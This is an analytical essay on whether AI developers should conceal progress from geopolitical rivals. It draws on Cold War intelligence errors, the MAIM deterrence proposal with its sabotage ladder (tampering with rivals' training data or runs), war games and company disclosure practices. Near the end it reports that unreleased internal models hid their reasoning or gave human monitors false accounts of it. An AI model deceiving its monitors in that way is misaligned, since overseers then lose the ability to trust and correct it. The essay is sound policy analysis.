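In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could reach the United States, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. That December American agencies thought it might have 500 operational ICBMs as early as mid-1960. By February 1960 they had lowered their forecasts, but these were still far too high. Parkinson and Potter (2011), in *Closing the Missile Gap*, a declassified CIA history, compare them with the true numbers of launchers:

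| Date | Actual | Main forecast | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

American radar and listening posts could follow the missile's tests, but they couldn't detect the Soviet decision, probably made in 1958, to deploy only a handful. Soviet leaders chose to wait for a better model because the missile's fuel had to stay extremely cold and could not remain in the tanks for long, and each launch site needed an enormous amount of equipment. American analysts saw the tests continue and concluded that large-scale deployment would follow.

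US intelligence agencies had little direct evidence of a large Soviet missile programme. In April 1960 an inter-agency group finished reviewing about 95 suspected launch sites, and the only one it could confirm was the test range. Roland Inlow, a CIA analyst, calculated that a large programme would need up to 500,000 construction workers, and he found no sign of them. The Air Force replied that the agencies were missing the evidence. According to the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), the estimators had decided that a lack of firm evidence of deployment didn't mean that no missiles had been deployed. Sherman Kent, who oversaw the estimates, wrote in 1961 that he would rather have given no numbers, but that the threat was too serious to leave them out.

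Self-interest made the estimates worse. Bird and Bird point out in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* that the highest figures came from the Air Force, which would get more money if the Soviet force was large. In August 1960 the Air Force predicted 700 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1963, while the Army and Navy predicted 200. Self-interest explains much of that gap, but even the lower prediction was too high.

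Two new sources settled the dispute. The first successful American spy satellite, in August 1960, brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights. In 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, told them the large Soviet missile force was a hoax. That September the agencies cut their estimate of existing launchers to between 10 and 25 in *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), later published by the Office of the Historian. They expected 75 to 125 launchers by mid-1963, when the true number was 91. The Air Force dissented and predicted 250.

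An invented example shows why wider coverage made so much difference. Suppose analysts think a rival is equally likely to have a large missile force, with ten launch complexes placed at random, or a tiny one that would not show up in photographs. Photographs of a tenth of the possible area would have a 35 per cent chance of missing all ten complexes, so if they show nothing, analysts should put the probability of a large force at 26 per cent. If photographs of half the area show nothing, the probability falls to about 0.1 per cent. But if a large force needed only one complex, the probability would still be 33 per cent after half the area had been photographed. An AI project may need only one site, and a photograph of a data centre doesn't show what the models inside can do.

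The United States responded to the supposed missile gap by speeding up its own programmes and did not attack. Bird and Bird conclude that the United States was ahead in ICBMs by 1961 and probably as early as 1959. *Are you really in a race?* estimates that the error brought the build-up of missiles forward by about five years. The search for the missing launchers was also dangerous. On 1 May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down a U-2 on its way to photograph suspected missile sites, and a summit between the two countries' leaders collapsed two weeks later. A developer that hides its progress may likewise provoke a rival into riskier spying, which could cause a crisis even if the rival never intended to attack.

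### States that gave up weapons and were not believed

President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, and the United States destroyed its stocks. In 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned such weapons but provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union signed too, then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. *Are you really in a race?* attributes this at least partly to a Soviet belief that the United States was ahead in the relevant science and would cheat. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the Soviet programme, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he had believed the United States was running a secret programme until he toured its former weapons sites in 1991.

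The United States wasn't hiding a programme, so secrecy can't be the whole explanation. Soviet officials may have believed in American cheating partly because it justified what they wanted to do anyway. American spies may also have encouraged the belief. In 2000 the historian and former diplomat Raymond Garthoff reported that the Federal Bureau of Investigation had used double agents to feed the Soviet Union false evidence of a continuing programme. If he was right, American intelligence helped undermine the trust that Nixon's announcement could have created.

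In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Investigators who searched the country after the 2003 invasion found no stockpiles of these weapons. Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. But it had destroyed many of them in secret and kept poor records, so it could not prove they were gone. It had also denied for four years that it had ever had an offensive biological programme, before admitting to one in 1995.

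Intelligence agencies had missed most of Iraq's nuclear sites before the 1991 war and were determined not to repeat the mistake. When UN inspectors returned in November 2002 and found no weapons stockpiles, American officials took this as a sign that Iraq was good at hiding them. In *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), the political scientist Robert Jervis argues that the agencies should have been much less certain. But he doubts that better analysis would have convinced them that Iraq had no active weapons programmes, because Saddam Hussein's behaviour was hard to explain if it had none.

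Saddam misjudged the situation too. He left some doubt about whether he had weapons of mass destruction in order to deter his enemies, but according to Steve Coll's *The Achilles Trap* (2024), he also assumed the CIA was good enough to know he had none. A developer could make the same mistake by playing down its progress and expecting a rival's spies to confirm that it was harmless.

The mistaken estimate was the main public argument for invading Iraq, but it may not have been decisive, because the Bush administration had other reasons. Of these cases, Iraq is the one in which overestimating a hidden programme came closest to causing a preventive war. The United States was far stronger than Iraq and expected to win quickly, whereas attacking the Soviet Union over the missile gap would have risked nuclear war.

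### When secrecy lulled the rival

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. The CIA had thought mid-1950 was the earliest possible date and mid-1953 the most likely. It repeated that estimate in a report dated 20 September, three weeks after the test, because the analysts who wrote it hadn't heard that an American aircraft had collected radioactive dust from the explosion. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the Manhattan Project, had expected the Soviet Union to need as long as 20 years because he thought it had little uranium ore and its industry was too backward. He also didn't know how much Soviet spies had stolen from his own laboratories.

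This underestimate may have helped keep the peace, since Truman did not feel he had to act in 1946. But the surprise of the Soviet atomic test in 1949 strengthened the case for the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon, which Truman ordered his scientists to pursue in January 1950. It also made later analysts more afraid of missing something. By the time of the missile gap, the Soviet Union had surprised them twice, first with the atomic test and then with Sputnik.

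The United States also underestimated the Soviet biological programme. It suspected a violation after an anthrax outbreak near a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979, but Western governments did not grasp the programme's scale until the scientist Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain in 1989. American officials had found it hard to believe that the Soviet Union would invest so heavily in weapons they had judged to be of little military use. The Soviet Union hid this huge programme while wrongly believing that the United States had one too.

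### The argument over openness

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who had once insisted that secrecy must never enter physics, joined the Allied bomb project in 1943. In 1944 he urged Roosevelt and the British prime minister, Winston Churchill, to tell Stalin about the bomb before it was ready, without sharing technical details. He thought the Soviet Union would find out anyway, that hearing the news from an ally would build some trust, and that an announcement after the bomb existed would look like a threat. Churchill was hostile, and in September he and Roosevelt agreed to keep the project secret and to make sure Bohr leaked nothing to the Russians.

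Secrecy kept the Manhattan Project from the public and most of Congress, but not from Stalin, the rival who mattered most, whose spies had already told him about it. When Truman told him in July 1945 that the United States had an unusually destructive new weapon, Stalin also knew how long his ally had kept it from him. Telling him earlier might have changed little. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), thinks Stalin would have wanted his own bomb anyway.

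Six days after Hiroshima, the US government published the Smyth report, a history of the Manhattan Project that set out what scientists could discuss in public and, by implication, what they couldn't. It showed foreign readers which methods had worked, and a Russian translation appeared within months. An early printing mentioned that fission products could "poison" a reactor and slow it down, but a later American edition left the sentence out. The Russian translators put it back, so they had evidently compared the two editions and could see what the Americans regretted publishing.

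The Acheson–Lilienthal report of 1946 described a system of nuclear control meant to make suspicion unnecessary. It rejected letting each country run its own nuclear plants under inspection, because the same plant could serve peace or war and inspectors would have to judge which was intended. Instead, an international authority would own the world's uranium mines and the dangerous plants. If a country then built such a plant of its own, or seized one, its intentions would be clear, and other countries would have perhaps a year before it had weapons. The United States would share its knowledge in stages. A revised version, the Baruch Plan, added punishments that no country could veto. The Soviet Union rejected it, partly because the United States would have kept its bombs until the system was working.

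Bohr returned to the question in June 1950 with an open letter to the United Nations calling for an "open world". He argued that countries could not trust one another without knowing about conditions in the others, and that effective arms control would first require free access to information. The Korean War began about two weeks later, and the letter had little effect.

In July 1955 President Eisenhower made a more limited offer, known as Open Skies. The United States and the Soviet Union would exchange plans of their military bases and let each other photograph them from the air. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev dismissed it as a way to spy. Secrecy gave his country a protection that the much more open United States lacked, because American bombers couldn't reliably hit bases they couldn't find. According to his son Sergei, Khrushchev also feared that if the Americans saw how weak Soviet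 defences were, they might be tempted to start a war sooner.

The strongest reason a state may have for hiding its forces is that revealing them can show an enemy where to strike, and this applies even to states that have no wish to attack anyone. Photographs that showed the United States how few bombers the Soviet Union had would also have shown American pilots where to find them. Khrushchev's refusal to allow aerial photography protected that information only briefly, since the U-2 first flew over the Soviet Union less than a year later. But because he refused, only the United States had the photographs, and the Soviet Union could not win trust by sharing them.

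In *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), Brendan Green and Austin Long examine the opposite choice, asking when a state gains by disclosing a secret military capability. A disclosed capability can deter a rival, but disclosure also helps the rival find a countermeasure. They argue that a state is more likely to reveal a capability if it has substitutes or if the rival could do little in response, and will usually conceal one that is both irreplaceable and easy to counter. Their evidence comes from the late Cold War, when the United States had secret ways of tracking Soviet submarines armed with nuclear missiles.

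By this reasoning, an AI developer should hide a training method that a competitor could copy within weeks but has less reason to hide a result that depends on computing power the competitor lacks. Green and Long focus mainly on countermeasures, though, and a developer that fears sabotage must also consider whether disclosure would provoke it. A rival that learns of a lead it can't match might try to destroy the computers behind it.

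### Why the guesses went wrong in both directions

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis argues that people fit ambiguous evidence to what they already believe. When a rival hides its work, they have less evidence to correct those beliefs, so they rely on them more. American analysts who thought the Soviet Union wanted superiority interpreted a series of missile tests as the start of a build-up. Groves thought Soviet industry was backward, so he wasn't alarmed when he heard little about a Soviet bomb.

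Jervis also describes two habits that make leaders' estimates of a rival too pessimistic. Leaders tend to see other governments as more united and more careful in their planning than they are, and they underestimate how threatening their own actions look. The idea that the Soviet Union had few missiles because its first model was too clumsy did not fit the view of the Soviet government as working steadily towards domination.

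Observers most often overestimated a rival when it seemed hostile and had already shown the necessary skill, as German physicists had by 1939 and the Soviet Union had by 1957. They underestimated a rival when they doubted its ability or, with the Soviet biological programme, its motive. Their estimates were also higher after a recent surprise, or when they believed that missing a threat would be much worse than raising a false alarm. Almost all of these cases involved secrecy, so secrecy alone can't explain why some estimates were too high and others too low. The sample is also biased towards large errors, because historians write less about estimates that were roughly right, such as the American estimate of the Soviet Union's medium-range missiles, which new evidence confirmed in September 1961.

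If AI follows the same pattern, a rival is more likely to overestimate what the best-known developers are hiding, because their public models have already shown what they can do. A developer with a modest reputation could probably hide a large gain more easily, but the gain would also cause a greater shock if it were discovered.

Khrushchev added bluffing to secrecy. In February 1959 he announced that the Soviet Union had organised the mass production of ICBMs, and by June CIA analysts had accepted the claim as fact. He wanted his country to look stronger than it was, to deter an attack and to gain influence in disputes such as that over Berlin. But the forecast of 500 missiles dated from December 1957, before this announcement, and the forecasts of 1960 relied mainly on missile tests. His boasts therefore probably made an existing error worse and harder to correct. They worked only because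 foreigners couldn't check them. The Allied fear of a German bomb shows that secrecy can also alarm a rival without boasting.

The bluff did further damage when it failed. On 21 October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the US deputy secretary of defense, made a speech telling the Soviet Union, in effect, that the United States knew it was ahead. *Are you really in a race?* suggests that this humiliated Khrushchev and led to the test, nine days later, of the largest bomb ever exploded. But Khrushchev had already announced the test on 17 October, so the speech can't have caused it. The speech may well have contributed to his decision in 1962 to put medium-range missiles in Cuba. The missiles would have made up for some of his shortage of ICBMs, and the decision brought the two countries close to war.

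A developer that hides a gain to avoid provoking a rival is trying to look weaker than it is, so it does not run the risk Khrushchev did, that his show of strength would be exposed as false. But many AI companies also want to impress investors. If a company boasts of breakthroughs and keeps the details secret, a foreign government will hear claims it can't check, much as American analysts did in 1959.

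## Expert assessments and war games on attacks against AI projects

No government is known to have attacked a rival's AI project to slow its progress, so judgements about what would provoke such an attack come from expert analysis and war games. These are weaker evidence than the nuclear record, but they deal directly with AI, and most of them involve two rivals that both have nuclear weapons.

### What leaders would have to expect

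In their RAND framework for judging the risk of preventive attack, Burdette and Demelash ask what states would do if rapid progress towards AGI continued, leaving aside how AGI might work. They use three scenarios to examine how the pressure to act might lead to war. They find that the risk depends on what leaders believe about advanced AI. Those beliefs involve four separate expectations, and hiding progress would affect each one differently, as the table shows. The table's second and third columns are inferences from the framework, not RAND's findings.

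| What the rival's leaders expect of AGI | While the gain stays hidden | If the rival discovers it |
|---|---|---|
| Explosive economic growth | Little changes, since growth on that scale would be hard to hide | The boom seems closer than the rival had thought |
| Decisive military advantage | The rival doesn't know that the advantage may be near | The rival suspects a military purpose |
| Rapid change | Progress looks slower than it is | Progress looks like a sudden jump |
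| A lasting lead for whoever is first | The developer looks easy to catch | The lead looks harder to close, because secrecy has kept others from copying |

Concealment can do the most good, and the most harm, by affecting whether rivals expect rapid change. It does little to change what leaders believe about AGI in general, which they learn from speeches, company forecasts and public models. Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, lists four powers that enthusiasts attribute to AGI: attacks that no other state can withstand, a shield against nuclear missiles, growth fast enough to change the balance of power, and tools for manipulating an adversary's politics. A leader who already believes in all four may fear a rival that hides its progress as much as one that announces it.

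Leaders may also be unsure how far the race has gone. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) divides it into four phases, in which both states are pursuing AGI, one is on the cusp of it, only one has it, and both have it. The war that Burdette and Demelash consider relatively more likely, one fought to preserve a monopoly, would occur in the third phase. But the phases might be hard to tell apart if AGI's emergence is neither a distinct event nor observable. A state might then fight for a monopoly it had already lost, or fail to notice a rival overtaking it.

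Jacob Stokes, an analyst at CNAS, wrote that the United States should consider striking Chinese data centres if a surprise breakthrough put China close to AGI or gave it AGI first. Progress that China had announced step by step would be less of a surprise. A Chinese developer that hid its progress would therefore risk creating the situation in which Stokes thinks an attack deserves consideration.

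### Whether AI could overturn nuclear deterrence

A developer has less to hide if Fearon is right that AGI would not let one nuclear power disarm another. A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden weapons at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to work, and nobody could rehearse them together. The defender could add decoys, move its forces at random, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or hide weapons inside the attacker's country. Fearon doubts that AGI could reliably estimate the chance of success, since it would have no real tests to learn from.

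Fearon's example is North Korea, which has about 2 per cent of China's population and a tiny economy, but whose nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. By the same logic, even enormous growth driven by AGI would not let a country conquer a nuclear-armed rival. He compares an intense conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk, whereas earlier wars were more like wrestling matches that the stronger side could win.

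Developers could safely announce most of their progress if leaders in Washington and Beijing accepted this argument, but those leaders may not. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who also contributed to the volume, warns that a state might feel it had to strike first if it believed a rival was close to neutralising its deterrent. Fearon thinks a premeditated nuclear first strike is unlikely and worries more about mutual fear during a crisis. The risk therefore depends on what kind of gain a developer hides. A rival might react little to discovering a secret model for writing software, but discovering one for tracking submarines could cause panic during a confrontation over Taiwan.

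Hidden cyber capabilities could discourage war or encourage it. Fearon suggests that if each side suspects the other has penetrated its military systems, both may hesitate to begin a complex operation that could fail. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe the danger of a state entering a confrontation without knowing that its systems are already compromised. Both sides might then expect to win.

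### Whether to tell leaders what AI might do

Clark's dilemma is whether to inform leaders about AI, and perhaps alarm them, or mostly leave the subject alone and hope that the machines will bring stability when they arrive. Staying quiet would conceal much more than a single developer's silence does, because it would hide the importance of the whole technology.

Rendall and colleagues think that disbelief may reduce the risk of preventive war. Superintelligence is still theoretical, so policymakers are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Another reason for restraint is that an attack might fail to eliminate the rival's programme. Rendall and colleagues also find it hard to imagine either superpower going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless.

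But disbelief also leaves leaders unprepared for the possibility that humans could lose control of AI far more intelligent than they are, which Rendall and colleagues consider a new danger. In a 2023 survey they cite, 40 per cent of AI researchers thought power-seeking AI was at least as likely as not to emerge by 2043. A government that regards AI as ordinary software has little reason to pay for precautions or seek an agreement with its rival.

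Disbelief may not last, either. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's slogan that whoever wins AI wins, and in 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Talk of winning doesn't prove that a leader expects superintelligence, and Rendall and colleagues write that China does not yet appear bent on racing to it. They think states would be especially likely to risk war if a rival's leading AIs were evidently undergoing an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build better successors in faster and faster cycles. Such evidence would end their disbelief and show them that they had little time left to act.

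So a nervous developer would most want to hide that its AI has greatly accelerated its own research. But other governments would need to know this to prepare for a loss of control, so hiding it might make a catastrophe more likely even if it prevented a war.

Advisers can be selective about what they tell leaders. Mueller advises the leading country not to oversell AGI's military potential while its rival feels insecure, and Fearon's argument about nuclear deterrence could calm leaders who had heard exaggerated claims. An adviser could also stress the risk of accidents and play down the risk of conquest. But the two warnings are hard to separate because both depend on AI becoming extremely powerful. A government that believes a foreign laboratory may lose control of its AI has a reason to sabotage that laboratory even if it trusts the people in charge.

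### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argue that a state that builds a far superior AI endangers its rivals' survival if it keeps control of the AI, and everyone's if it loses control. They conclude that rivals will disable any project that seems likely to lead to either outcome, and that a state that understands this will not bid for dominance. They call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and believe it already describes the position of the AI superpowers, with no treaty needed.

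Hendrycks and colleagues give an example of an escalation ladder in which a rival begins with espionage. It then turns to covert sabotage, using hackers or insiders to tamper with the training data or degrade the training process so that the finished model performs poorly. Next come open cyberattacks on data centres or nearby power plants, then physical attacks on them, and finally wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks are probably unnecessary. The outcome of a training run is hard to predict even without interference, which makes sabotage easier to disguise.

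Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a developer could protect itself. Building a data centre deep underground could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars. Rivals could sabotage the site during construction, and insiders and hackers would remain a threat afterwards. Even rumours that a state was fortifying its data centres could frighten its rivals, so they recommend that states agree not to fortify them.

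MAIM depends on each side seeing what the other is doing. A state that wants to sabotage only dangerous projects has to distinguish them from data centres that run consumer services. Hendrycks and colleagues rely on espionage for this at first. They consider it fairly easy, and say that a previously unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most companies' projects. The threat of sabotage would then give states the leverage to demand inspections. Eventually, AI systems might inspect a site and report whether it was creating destabilising new models without revealing other secrets.

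A developer that hides its progress weakens this arrangement, because its rival may miss a dangerous project or sabotage a harmless one by mistake. The developer may still want to hide, because a rival can't sabotage a project it hasn't found. Hendrycks and colleagues instead expect states to accept more transparency to reduce the risk of sabotage. That seems most plausible for a developer that has already been caught or expects to be.

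The attacker also faces a conflict between secrecy and deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues say that deterrence requires each side's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge. But if covert sabotage works well, the developer may blame a disappointing model on its own mistakes and try again. The attacker would then have gained time without deterring further attempts.

### Objections to MAIM

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary by three RAND analysts (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), identified several major shortcomings in the proposal soon after it appeared. One of the three later summarised them in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. The analysts argued that the threat isn't credible because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. In their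 view, intelligence about the other side's progress would be too unreliable to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. They also doubted that the threat would deter a developer that hoped to reach superintelligence first.

*Superintelligence Strategy* partly answers these objections. Hendrycks and colleagues could reply to the first that a rival needs to disable only the project that threatens it, and would normally use hackers and insiders instead of missiles. This reply is stronger if a country's best work is concentrated in one place. Mueller considers the American AI sector large and varied enough to be hard to attack effectively, and a company that lost one training run could start another.

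To deal with unreliable intelligence, they propose espionage followed by inspection, but much would depend on the quality of both. In an invented example, a project has a 1 per cent chance each month of crossing a line its rival considers dangerous. The rival's spies would detect a crossing 80 per cent of the time, but would also raise a false alarm in 5 per cent of ordinary months. When they raise an alarm, there is only about a 14 per cent chance that the project has crossed the line. Inspections that cut the false alarm rate to 0.5 per cent would raise that chance to 62 per cent.

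If the developer instead hid its work well enough to halve the spies' chance of noticing that the project had crossed the line, only about 7 per cent of alarms would be correct. A cautious rival would start to ignore the alarms, which is what the developer wants, but a frightened one would attack anyway, and more than nine times out of ten it would hit a project that hadn't crossed the line.

The lack of a threshold is the hardest objection to answer. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make the escalation ladder clear, but the ladder ranks possible responses without specifying what level of AI progress should trigger them. They worry most about what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research and improve themselves in a loop. A company could begin one through internal deployment, with no launch or announcement for a rival to notice. The start of a recursion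 would be the most natural threshold, but it would also be among the easiest to cross in secret.

A state may not wait for its rival to reach a particular level of AI progress before quietly sabotaging it. In Root's one-shot game, each side does best by sabotaging the other regardless of progress. The RAND critics' argument that nobody would start a war on poor intelligence applies less to hacking that a government expects to be able to deny. The prospect of retaliation in kind may not deter such a government either. Mueller, citing his commentary with Rehman and Mazarr, observes that a state losing the race might happily accept damage to its own AI sector if the leader's more valuable sector suffered too. He compares this to trading a rook for a queen in chess.

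### Surviving an attack instead of hiding from one

Mueller has since helped develop a strategy that gives a rival less reason to attack. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI sector resilient and prepare to counter new military capabilities that adversaries develop with AI. They aim to avoid disaster however the AI race goes, rather than to win or slow it. They model the strategy on the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War.

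A developer that could recover quickly from an attack would have less need to hide its progress. It should want its rival to know it has backups, because they can discourage an attack only if the rival knows about them, although even secret backups can limit the damage. It might still conceal where the backups are.

Making AI projects resilient conflicts with MAIM, which holds that they must stay vulnerable because rivals have no protection against domination or disaster if nobody can disable a project. Preparations for resilience might also provoke an attack before they are finished. Mueller notes that desperation drove Japan into a disastrous war in 1941, and he thinks Chinese leaders might feel something similar if they faced decisive defeat in the race to AGI. But he also thinks the US government could not easily make the American AI sector fragile enough to reassure anyone, because the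 sector is spread among private firms with overlapping capabilities.

Resilience also works better against missiles than against hackers. Mueller points out that a state has little reason not to try an attack that costs almost nothing, even if it is very unlikely to succeed. Protection also costs money and can slow research, so he expects companies to resist it unless they are convinced of the danger. An attacker can look for whatever weak point remains.

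### Whether openness would calm a rival

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, considers ambiguity more dangerous than AGI itself. She expects miscalculation to be most likely before AGI arrives, when states don't know how capable their rivals are or what those rivals would do with the technology. She argues that moving through this period quickly and visibly could be safer than prolonging it. Published test results and information about the amount of computing used would be enough for governments to keep their expectations up to date, without seeing a model's code or training data.

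On this view, concealment is a mistake even when it succeeds, because it prolongs the ambiguous period. But Kreps's argument combines more visibility with more speed, and these may have opposite effects. In Powell's models, more visibility can help a rival see that a shift in power is gradual, while more speed makes the shift more dangerous. Kreps also accepts that openness involves a prisoner's dilemma, since a state that discloses its progress may fall behind one that doesn't. China, for example, might calculate that secrecy would give it an advantage. She expects openness to grow in small, verifiable steps.

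Brundage thinks speed is a danger in itself, because companies in a close race neglect safety. He observes that outside testing before a release often lasts days or weeks, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes held models back for many months. With shorter delays, companies can't hide a model for as long, but they also have less time to find its faults.

He wants governments to agree on safety and security standards, check compliance, and punish violations with measures ranging from trade restrictions to, in extreme cases, the threat of force. He distinguishes this from a preemptive strike because the target would have broken a rule everybody knew. Under such a system, hiding a project would often itself be a violation.

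Vaynman and Volpe doubt that inspections of this kind could work for general-purpose AI models. Inspectors would have to see algorithms, training data and plans for using the models, which would expose military and commercial secrets well beyond what the agreement covers. Inspectors at a nuclear power station, by contrast, learn little about a country's conventional forces. Vaynman and Volpe call this a "dead zone" for arms control, where states prefer to hide what they have even if mutual restraint would benefit both sides.

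They expect AI breakthroughs to remain fairly visible, because companies profit from publicity. They also expect the major powers to reach important milestones at about the same time, which would leave little opportunity for a decisive bid for power. If they are right about both, the risk of preventive attack is low and hiding a gain offers little protection. But they add that a state could use a visible commercial industry to disguise military work. A rival might watch every product launch and still be suspicious about how the same models were being used elsewhere.

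The proposed solution is a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would keep military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, for example by running it on separate hardware or giving it verifiable technical markers. This would reveal a system's purpose without revealing everything it can do. But it would do little to reassure a rival that feared economic defeat or an accident with a wholly civilian model.

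The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar distinction between kinds of openness in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), which predates the present rivalry. He worried that sharing AI methods and code would make the race closer and lead competitors to accept greater risks. He was more favourable to openness about safety work, plans and goals. A developer could follow this advice by guarding its methods while telling other countries what it intended to do, but it would still have to decide whether to disclose its progress.

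### Reassurance about intentions

*The Manhattan Trap* (2024), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that the belief motivating a race to superintelligence also makes racing dangerous. An American government would race because it believed superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage. If that belief is correct, China has an equally strong reason to stop the United States from building superintelligence, by force if necessary. Katzke and Futerman conclude that both countries would be better off if neither raced, provided each could trust the other to hold back, so they favour cooperation with verification.

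A rival can't respond to a project it doesn't know about, so a secret race could avoid this trap, but only if it stayed secret until the finish. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a very large government project could, and note that satellites would easily spot one in the American desert. Secrecy would also undermine the trust that Katzke and Futerman's alternative depends on.

*Demonstrating Restraint* considers another alternative, in which the United States reassures its rivals that it will not use powerful AI to threaten them. This wouldn't require a developer to hide its capabilities. It would work only if rivals believed the assurances, and Mueller offers three cautions about that. First, reputations change slowly, and foreign governments tend to notice whatever confirms their suspicions. Second, when a country's words and actions conflict, they believe the actions. Third, promises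 to cooperate are subject to the commitment problem.

Concealment especially damages this kind of reassurance. If the United States promised restraint and China then discovered an undeclared model far ahead of the public ones, China would probably judge American intentions more by the model than by the promise. An American company could cause this by hiding a model on its own, even if the government had made the promise sincerely.

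Mueller thinks reassurance may be easier with other countries than with China, at least for now. He suggests several forms of reassurance, including technology exchanges between American and Chinese firms. A group of allied countries that excludes China might also reassure it, if Chinese leaders expected the allies to restrain the United States. But sharing technology can strengthen the rival it is meant to calm. Mueller therefore looks for measures that reassure without making an attack easier, such as talks about risks both countries face.

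Following Mueller's advice against overselling AGI is a less drastic option for developers than concealment. They can report their results accurately and drop the claims about world-changing military power. This removes some of the alarm without leaving a secret for a rival to discover. Mueller doubts that the US government could bring about this restraint, because companies have much more influence on what people expect of AGI.

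### What the war games tested

War games make players choose under pressure, against opponents with their own plans. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues, draws on 43 sessions of the game Intelligence Rising, held over four years. Players act as governments and AI companies, deciding what to develop and how to deal with one another as AI becomes more powerful. The facilitators found that races destabilised the simulated world. Players often reached international agreements, but these were fragile, and cybersecurity strongly affected who controlled the technology.

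The importance of cybersecurity suggests that a leading team could not count on keeping its advantage to itself. But Gruetzemacher and colleagues did not test whether rivals attacked more often when a team hid a gain than when it announced one. They drew their lessons from the facilitators' experience, which can reveal recurring patterns but can't isolate the effect of secrecy. The games also predate the AI systems of 2025 and 2026, so the players knew less about what such systems could do.

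In one of RAND's Day After AGI exercises, run on its *Infinite Potential* platform, players face a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They play the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior group that advises the US president on security. They assess what the attack means for the country, discuss options and recommend a response. Establishing who or what was behind the attack emerged as a key need, because the international response depended on it.

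This exercise did not test concealment either. It begins after an attack by AI agents rather than by a state trying to stop a rival. All the players are on the American side, so it can't show how a foreign government would react to American secrecy. It does raise a related problem for secretive developers, because if a government can't tell whether rogue AI or a foreign state has attacked it, a country known to be hiding advanced AI would be an obvious suspect.

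In one AI war game, non-nuclear missile strikes destroyed data centres and, with them, much of the world's computing power. This shows only that such strikes can arise in a game. Players don't have to live with the consequences of a war, and a group already interested in AI risk may take superintelligence more seriously than a real cabinet would. By RAND's reasoning about leaders' beliefs, taking it more seriously would by itself make the players more willing to attack.

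To test concealment, organisers would give one team a large gain and vary between sessions whether the rival team heard about it, discovered it by spying or never learned of it. They would also need sessions with no gain, to show how often players attack a silent rival that has nothing to hide. Running enough sessions would be very difficult. If players attacked in 20 per cent of games with an announced gain and 40 per cent with a hidden one, researchers would need about 80 games of each kind to have a good chance of detecting the difference, and Intelligence Rising took four years to reach 43 games.

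## What AI companies and governments disclose and withhold now

AI companies already face the choice that such a war game would test. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were keeping their strongest models to themselves but telling outsiders a good deal about how fast those models were improving.

### How far ahead the internal models are

Mills (2026) reports in *AI employees sound alarm* (Axios, 24 November) that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. She cites more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. They told her that many employees no longer believe the companies can release these models safely, because the models have become difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some models have hidden their reasoning or given human monitors a false account of it.

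Employees are debating whether to stop releasing the most advanced models and use them only internally, or to stop training new ones. Some want the companies to keep the models internal but sell access to their abilities through products for business, science and mathematics. An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model so that it could add more security.

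As Mills reports them, neither reply disputes that stronger models exist. But her sources did not quantify "far more powerful", and employees who want AI development to slow down have a reason to stress how dangerous the models are.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published its findings on 5 November. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, METR lists three unreleased models under codenames. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. When METR published, Model 2 had been finished for at least three months but was still unavailable to customers.

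In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo guessed that three to nine months typically pass between the first appearance of a frontier capability and its public announcement. Model 2's delay fit his range but had not ended, and Anthropic may replace the model without ever releasing it.

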